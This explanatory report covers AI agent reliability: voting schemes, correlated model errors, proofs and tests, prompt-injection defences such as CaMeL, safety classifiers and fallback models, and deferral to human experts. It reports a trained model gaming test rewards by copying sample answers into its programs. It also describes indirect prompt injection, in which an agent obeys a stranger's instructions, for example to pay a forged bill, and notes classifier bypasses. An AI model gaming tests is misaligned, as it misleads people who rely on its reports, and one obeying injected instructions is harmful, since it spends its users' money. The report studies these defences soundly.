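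*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error before it spreads matters more than lowering the error rate. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step and the checks are perfect. If a check follows every step and the agent repeats each failed step, it needs about 101 calls to complete 100 steps. If the only check comes at the end and the agent restarts after a failure, it needs about 273. For 1,000 steps, it needs about 1,010 calls with a check after every step and about 23 million with a single check at the end. Repeating a failed step works only if the agent can undo it, which excludes steps such as sending a payment.

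### A million steps without an error

Few tasks have a perfect check for every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used votes instead. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Models that had to write out the whole solution themselves had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

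The new system, called MAKER, repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. A fresh call gives the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model has to return one move and the position that results from it.
2. Software discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format.
3. The system keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the next call.

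Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They set k to 3 and limited answers to 750 tokens. The first vote on each move used a temperature of 0, so the model picked its most likely tokens. Later votes used 0.1, which added a little randomness. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The run took more than 3.1 million calls because each move needed at least three votes. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the run probably produced over 800 million tokens. Before choosing a model, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole task with each candidate. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost of the commercial models, and using it saved thousands of dollars.

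Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened only once or twice in the whole run. It happened much more often when the software accepted long answers and repaired faulty formats. Constrained decoding would have prevented faulty formats, hiding a sign that an answer might be wrong.

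### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The series right, wrong, right, right, right ends with the right answer three ahead and has probability p⁴(1 − p). Its mirror image (wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong) ends with the wrong answer three ahead and has probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first series is therefore (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second.

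Every winning series has a mirror image, and the ratio is always the same because a winning series contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. The right answer therefore wins (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as often as the wrong one, and the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

error per step = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are:

| Required lead k | Error per step | Chance of completing the puzzle | Average votes per step |
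|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 takes a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. A lead of 3 was enough for GPT-4.1 mini because it was more accurate than this. With one error in 1,000 votes, a lead of 2 gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle and a lead of 3 gives 99.9%. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because wrong votes are often split among several answers, which makes any one of them less likely to reach the required lead.

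The required lead grows very slowly with task length. At p = 0.99, a task a million times longer would need a lead only three votes larger.

Small steps are necessary because two votes count as equal only if they match completely. If each call had to produce 100 moves with 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right. According to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, requiring the same lead in votes would then cost 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

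### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, so they put the strategy in every prompt. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. Each step therefore had one right answer, and three short lists contained all the information needed for the next call.

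Most office work lacks these features. Someone planning a company's office move doesn't know all the steps in advance, and an early decision may depend on details that a short summary leaves out. Two good emails rarely match word for word, so the system would need another model to judge whether two votes mean the same thing, and that model could also be wrong.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model split up multiplication problems and used votes to choose both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that the steps don't always have to be known beforehand, but multiplication problems still have a single right answer, which makes votes easy to compare.

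### When a model repeats its mistake

More votes help only if the right answer is the most common one. If all wrong votes agree and the model is right 60% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes raises its accuracy on that step to 77%. If the model is right 40% of the time, a lead of 3 lowers its accuracy to 23%, and a lead of 10 lowers it to 2%. One such step is enough to spoil a task, even if the model makes no other errors.

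MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model misread the list for one peg and took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. Some of these answers put 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so the same misreading counted as two different answers. This split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

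Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked for such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution has only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The prompt again contained a correct strategy. Most steps were easy, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. An average would hide this, because a model that is wrong 60% of the time on one step out of 195 and never on the others has an average error rate of 0.3%.

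Their remedy, called LEAD, lets the model look ahead. The system first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at once, starting from the current position and also from the position one move earlier. The system discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made. It then takes the current move from the remaining predictions and collects votes until one move leads by 3.

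Starting earlier helps because some positions are hard only when the model starts from them. On one position in the puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, and how many tokens it used per attempt.

| Model and n | One answer per step | Votes, lead of 3 | LEAD | Tokens, votes | Tokens, LEAD |
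|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.4 million | 7.8 million |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% | 1.6 million | 8.9 million |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.1 million | 43.5 million |

Votes failed for GPT-5.2 at n = 15 but worked at n = 16, even though that puzzle is longer. A developer therefore can't assume that a system that completes a long task will complete a shorter one. LEAD also wasn't always better than plain votes. With the Qwen model at n = 14, plain votes solved every puzzle and LEAD solved 84%. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, all the first answers often contained the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers from 17 to 70, which helps explain the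 high token count.

The comparison may be a little unfair to votes, because Pushkin and Abbé tested them without a filter to reject impossible positions. On its hardest steps, o4-mini mostly chose the right move but left one red piece out of a long row when it wrote down the new position. A program could detect this by counting the pieces. MAKER's software used a similar check, accepting a position only if it contained each of the 20 disks exactly once. If a model is right 40% of the time and a filter removes all its wrong answers, each usable vote takes 2.5 calls on average.

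### Votes from different models

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tend to fail on different steps, which suggests letting several models vote. A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rough idea of what such votes are worth. If N votes have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Here ρ is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if all voters fail on the same questions. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. The paper tested whether prompts that suggest different strategies to the same model would help on competition mathematics, and concluded that they don't.

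*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation for three kinds of panel. The last two columns apply the formula to these results.

| Voters | Average error correlation | Value of four votes | Value of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

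Using different model families helped, but their errors were still far from independent. The formula also ignores whether the wrong answers are the same. If three models give three different wrong answers and two others give the right one, the right answer wins even though most of the models were wrong.

This seems to happen often in competition mathematics. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The most common answer was right for 36.7% of the problems. A panel of models from different families also solved the problems independently, and its majority chose among the same 12 solutions. Its choice was right for 56.7% of the problems. No method of choosing could have done better, because the remaining problems had no right solution among the 12. The gain was only six problems, but it was the same size when another model wrote the solutions.

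Agreement can also serve as a confidence score. The next table shows results for a panel of four models that answers only when all four agree. Asterisks mark figures calculated from Liu's results.

| Test | Coverage | Right when all agree | All agree on the same wrong answer, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13%* | 76.9% | 3.0% |
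| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48%* | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On mathematics, agreement between the models is a very good reason to trust an answer. On the other two tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, almost a quarter or more of the unanimous answers were wrong, and no stricter agreement rule could remove these errors because the models already all agreed. In some of the science questions, all four models gave a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one. The panel's overall accuracy was surprisingly low for models of this strength, at 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, so a problem with the prompts or the marking may have caused some of the shared mistakes.

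*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found many shared mistakes among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if different companies had made them. Voting may therefore improve results less when the models are more accurate.

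A vote can also be worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but counting votes could not identify which one. Liu acknowledges that voting has the same limitation when panel members differ a lot in ability. If a developer knows which model is best and has to answer every question, using that model alone may be cheaper and more accurate.

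### Releasing only what passes a check

A check can reject a mistake that every voter makes if it works differently from the voters. Another language model is therefore a doubtful choice for the check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In Liu's experiment on AIME 2024, choosing solutions by a single model's scores gave 30.0% accuracy, while a simple vote gave 36.7%.

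Proofs and software tests are more independent. Suppose a system writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 are right. A set of tests passes 80% of the right programs and 10% of the wrong ones. Alternatively, the developer could release only programs with a formal proof of correctness, which the system can write for 40% of the right ones.

| Rule | Right, released | Wrong, released | Coverage | Selective error |
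|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 700 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| Release what passes the tests | 560 | 30 | 59% | 5% |
| Release what has a proof | 280 | 0 | 28% | 0% |

Requiring a proof removes all errors but also withholds 420 correct programs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake, as with any other form of abstention.

Proof assistants such as Lean provide this kind of check for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean verifies that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Unless Lean itself has a bug, an invalid proof can't pass. But Lean checks only the formal version of the theorem, so if that version leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, Lean may accept a correct proof of a different theorem.

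Automatic checks may cover only some of a model's results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, after giving it roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), not every manuscript has a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain problems.

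*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. A formal check of an argument would catch a sign error that breaks it. If OpenAI had released only main results with a Lean proof, it would have held back about 58% of them, probably including many correct ones. It chose instead to publish the rest, record corrections and add more Lean proofs later.

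An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended formal proofs wherever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group also asked for money to help researchers understand the results. A Lean check does not help with that, and it does not establish that a theorem is new or interesting.

### Why tests are weaker than proofs

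Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. A test runs a program on a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests may miss a bug because none of the inputs triggers it. They may also reject a correct program because the expected output is wrong or because they check for a detail that the task never specified.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. It had selected problems that models often failed, so this share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, at least 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. An agent that released only repairs that passed these tests would withhold some correct ones, and training a model with these tests would penalise correct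 repairs.

Tests written by AI have similar problems. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, generated tests for programming puzzles with known correct solutions. These solutions passed only 77.4% of the time when a model wrote the test inputs directly, and 87.9% when it used a program designed to generate them.

Wu and colleagues determined the expected output for new puzzles by running several AI-written solutions and taking the most common result. On 500 existing puzzles, this result was right for 89.9% of the tests when four solutions came from one model, and for 92.6% when two came from each of two model families. Mixing families removed about a quarter of the errors. The exact gain is uncertain, because a similar experiment in the same paper found 94.4% for four solutions from the first model alone.

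Small error rates also compound across tests. With eight solutions per puzzle, 94.7% of the voted outputs were right. But when Wu and colleagues used these outputs to choose the best solution for each puzzle, the chosen solution passed all the real tests for only 85% of the puzzles.

Wu and colleagues then had people check 150 of the new puzzles and found that the voted outputs were wrong for 12.7% of them. Nearly all of these mistakes happened because the puzzle did not say how a program should read its input and print its result, which left the expected output empty. Voting could not correct this, so the researchers added a simple rule that rejects tests with an empty expected output.

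Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a program is right when the task is hard. The tests in the earlier example passed 80% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. If a system is right on 70% of its attempts, 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it is right on 5% of its attempts, 70% of the programs that pass are wrong. Repeating the task until a program passes doesn't change this share and only ensures that the system eventually releases something, so the system should limit its attempts and abstain if none passes.

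A model can also learn to pass tests without solving the task. Wu and colleagues examined 700 programs written by a model they had trained with test results as the reward. In 60 of them, the model had copied the sample answers into the program or produced a fixed guess. Fifty-nine of these failed tests the model had not seen. The one that passed also contained a correct general solution.

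## What do security limits and output filters cost in useful work?

Tests and votes can catch a model's own mistakes, but other people can also make an agent go wrong. An agent that reads emails, web pages or files may come across instructions that a stranger wrote for it, such as an order to pay money into an account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a failure in which the agent obeys something it was only supposed to read.

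Screening the text an agent reads for suspicious instructions helps only up to a point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a model can't recognise hostile text by whether it changes the model's behaviour, because useful evidence does too. Developers can instead limit what the agent can do, so that it can do little harm even if it follows hostile instructions. These limits also block some of the work its user wants done.

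### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers mainly use three restrictions:

- Fixing the plan first. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes out the steps as a program. A separate model reads the untrusted text. It can return a value, such as a date or an amount, but cannot use any tools.
- Tracking the data. Software labels each value with its source and passes the label on to anything calculated from that value. A sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, rejects values from untrusted sources.
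- Limiting the tools. The agent gets only the tools that its task needs, so an agent that summarises transactions can't make payments.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with data tracking. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that whenever the agent calls a tool, CaMeL checks the tool, the values passed to it and the sources of those values against its policy.

Suppose a bank customer gives such an agent four requests.

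| Request | Fixed plan only | Fixed plan and data tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise last month's payments | Works | Works |
| Pay £50 to the account number in this message | Works | Works |
| Pay the bill in this file | Works, but would also pay a forged bill | Blocked |
| Read this file and do what it says | Usually impossible | Blocked |

The third request fails under data tracking because the amount and account number come from a file that someone else may have written. In the fourth, the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to have access to them.

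### How many tasks agents still complete

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents simulated office and personal tasks, with and without injected instructions. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the data checks off and on. They also cite results for TypeGuard, a similar system, on tasks in a workplace chat program. *SPA* (2026) reports the same comparison for its own system, averaged over AgentDojo's task sets. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

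| System and tasks | Data checks off | Data checks on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, workplace chat | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA, average of task sets | 53.0% | 29.0% |

In each case, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Because there were only 16 banking tasks, each CaMeL figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, but the similar results elsewhere make a large loss credible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of useful work on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Garby and colleagues found a much larger loss, but their results cover only banking and may not be typical of the whole benchmark.

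Most of the lost tasks were like the bill in the file. With SPA's checks on, about 53% of runs stopped before the agent did anything, typically because the plan passed text from an untrusted tool to a more trusted one. Strict data tracking makes it impossible for the agent to complete three tasks in the banking tests, named by Garby and colleagues, that require it to read a file and then act on it.

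The checks stopped few additional attacks. With the checks off, one attack in 240 succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and four in 382 with MiMo-v2.5. None succeeded with the checks on. SPA's checks reduced successful attacks from four to zero in 949 runs. Fixing the agent's plan in advance had already stopped most other attacks. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never include.

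SPA's checks therefore lost 24 tasks per hundred and prevented about 0.4 successful attacks per hundred attacked runs. Even if every run were attacked, the checks would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 57 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That much harm is plausible for a company's bank account but not for a restaurant search. If attacks are rare, the harm has to be much greater. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. An attacker who studied a particular system might succeed more often, which would make the checks more valuable.

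### Reducing the loss

The loss also depends on how strict the data rules are. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the policy of FIDES, a system that spreads labels through everything the agent handles, and 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which is also based on where data came from. An agent whose only defence was repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results completed 83.7%.

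Another remedy is to approve certain data in advance. In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planning model can mark a value as acceptable before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planning model could approve the use of the amount in that file. This raised the share of banking tasks completed from 62.5% to 75% with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 54.2% to 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. Even without these exceptions, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 completed more tasks than CaMeL did with its checks on.

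The exceptions let through two attacks in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, and the bill was forged. Tracking where the data came from can't prevent this, because a genuine bill would come from the same file. The agent would have to judge whether the bill was plausible.

The system can also ask a person to approve a blocked step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that an agent that did not track data asked for 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as one that asked only when a data check failed. Both completed the same share of tasks.

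A filter that looks for attacks can reduce useful work as much as these designs do. *CT0* (2026) reports that, in tests on AgentDojo, one such filter reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also reduced completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32.

### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Developers also use filters to stop users from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores how dangerous each request or answer seems, and the system blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also causes more false refusals.

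Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The table shows three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |

At the middle threshold, the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and blocks only 0.1% of harmless ones. Yet 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common. A company can therefore truthfully say that it refuses one harmless request in a thousand, even though most of its refusals are mistakes.

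This can still be the right choice. If refusing a harmless request loses F points and answering a dangerous one loses H, then by Chow's rule the system should block a request with a chance q of being dangerous when

q > F/(F + H)

If H is 1,000 times F, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. At that ratio, the middle threshold in the table loses the fewest points. Moving to the low threshold blocks four more dangerous requests and 9,000 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if H is more than 2,250 times F.

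Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, it trained a stricter classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way past the first one. The new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

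### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of what it calls constitutional classifiers. The company writes rules describing which content it allows, has a model generate many examples from those rules, and trains the classifiers on the examples. The classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

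*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that uses less compute and compares it with three others. People tried to defeat each system, and the researchers counted an attack as a serious bypass if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
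|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system first uses a probe on the guarded model, and running the probe takes almost no computing power. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged. The probe can be very cautious because a false alarm uses a little more computing power but doesn't by itself block an answer. The probe and the larger classifier also tended to make different mistakes, which makes them more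 useful together.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation and cuts refusals by 87%. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% rate published in 2025 to the new rate of 0.05%. The older design in the table refused 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is only about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems, so its clearest advantage is how little computation it adds. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some dangerous ones.

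The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table because serious bypasses are so rare. If the final system were no safer than the third and all attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one bypass in 198,000 attempts.

### Passing the request to another model

The average refusal rate doesn't show how often a filter blocks people whose work resembles what it is meant to stop. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about health and schoolwork. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests from Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still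 do not reach the model, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their research.

Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to a less capable model instead of simply refusing them. This is a fallback, like a simple controller taking over from a complex one in a car. Currently, blocked biology requests to Anthropic's Fable models go to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8.

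A strict threshold loses less useful work if flagged requests fall back to a weaker model. In the earlier example, suppose the weaker model gives harmless users 90% of the main model's value and cannot help with the dangerous requests. Each harmless request diverted to it then loses a tenth of F. If H is 1,000 times F, the low threshold is now better than the middle one, even though it diverts 10,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000. The fallback works only if the weaker model is good enough for harmless work and too weak to do serious harm. Research that requires the stronger model gains little from it.

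*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows how much a fallback model can affect results. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

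The overall score hardly changed because few of the questions triggered the classifiers. On the science questions, the fallback recovered nearly 38 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have answered most of the blocked questions correctly. The gap between the models can be wider on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

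Benchmark scores for such a product describe a combination of models. Artificial Analysis marks these results "Default Fallback", including the AA-Omniscience scores for Fable 5.1. The amount of fallback depends on how the evaluator counts it:

- In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index for Fable 5. Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of user sessions.
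- In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1.

These figures don't show whether fallback became rarer, since a task, a session and a token are different units. Benchmarks with many science questions also trigger the classifiers more often than ordinary use does.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the apps show a notice when a fallback happens and name the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. Developers who connect their own software to Claude have to turn on the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns no answer.

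OpenAI limited the cybersecurity work GPT-6 Astra could do when it launched the model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version would review code for security flaws and repair them but refuse more advanced tasks, such as showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security staff often need such a demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real, and OpenAI planned to allow more of this defensive work through a separate programme. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, but did not say how often. If a check pauses an action in ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a task run through a developer's own software stops.

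OpenAI tested Astra without these safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and reported a score of 100%. OpenAI restricted the public version because the model has this ability, so a customer who gave it the same kind of task at launch would have got a refusal.

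## Who handles the cases the system leaves, and does the combination do better?

When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, a weaker model often answers it instead. In other settings, a person handles the withheld case, or nobody does. The system's own error rate describes only part of the result, because the person who takes over also makes mistakes and has limited time.

### Learning to defer

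Chow's threshold for abstaining gives the same value to every case the system hands to a person. This would suit someone who is equally good at every case, but few people are.

| Type of letter | Number | System right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 96% |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 80% | 90% |
| Damaged | 100 | 55% | 50% |

The system alone gets 883 letters right and the expert alone gets 896. If the system hands over every letter on which its confidence is below 75%, the expert receives only the damaged ones and the total falls to 878. With a threshold of 85%, the system hands over 400 letters and the total rises to 908. The total is highest, at 913, when the system hands over only the 300 ambiguous letters.

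In learning to defer, developers train the system to find such an arrangement. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the idea to research on abstention and dates the first framework to 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all mistakes count equally and the expert's time is free, the system should hand over a case x if

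chance that its best answer is right, given x ≤ chance that the expert is right, given x

To teach a system this rule, they treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. The system divides a total of 100% among all the answers, and training reduces the following loss on past cases:

loss = −log q(right answer) − m · log q(hand over)

Here q is the share the system gives to an answer, and m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always favours the right answer, but favours a handover only on cases the expert got right. For an ambiguous letter, the ideal shares are 0.8/1.9 (42%) for the system's best answer and 0.9/1.9 (47%) for "hand over", so the expert gets the letter.

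A developer could also train the system on its own, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained on all the data, its line will probably fit neither group. A model trained together with the handover rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

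The expert may also know things that the system doesn't, such as what a patient said during an examination. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that such knowledge can let a person outperform even the best possible classifier. But the system learns the expert's strengths from past decisions, and those strengths can change. For example, a rule trained on an experienced clerk's record may hand over the wrong letters once a trainee takes the job. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

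### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden used a much simpler rule. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

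*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

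| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers fell by 12% with AI support, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall could be due to chance. Because the top of that range is below 20%, the trial met its goal of showing that AI support did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%.

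The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found after the follow-up period or never. The European position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. The trial can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the images.

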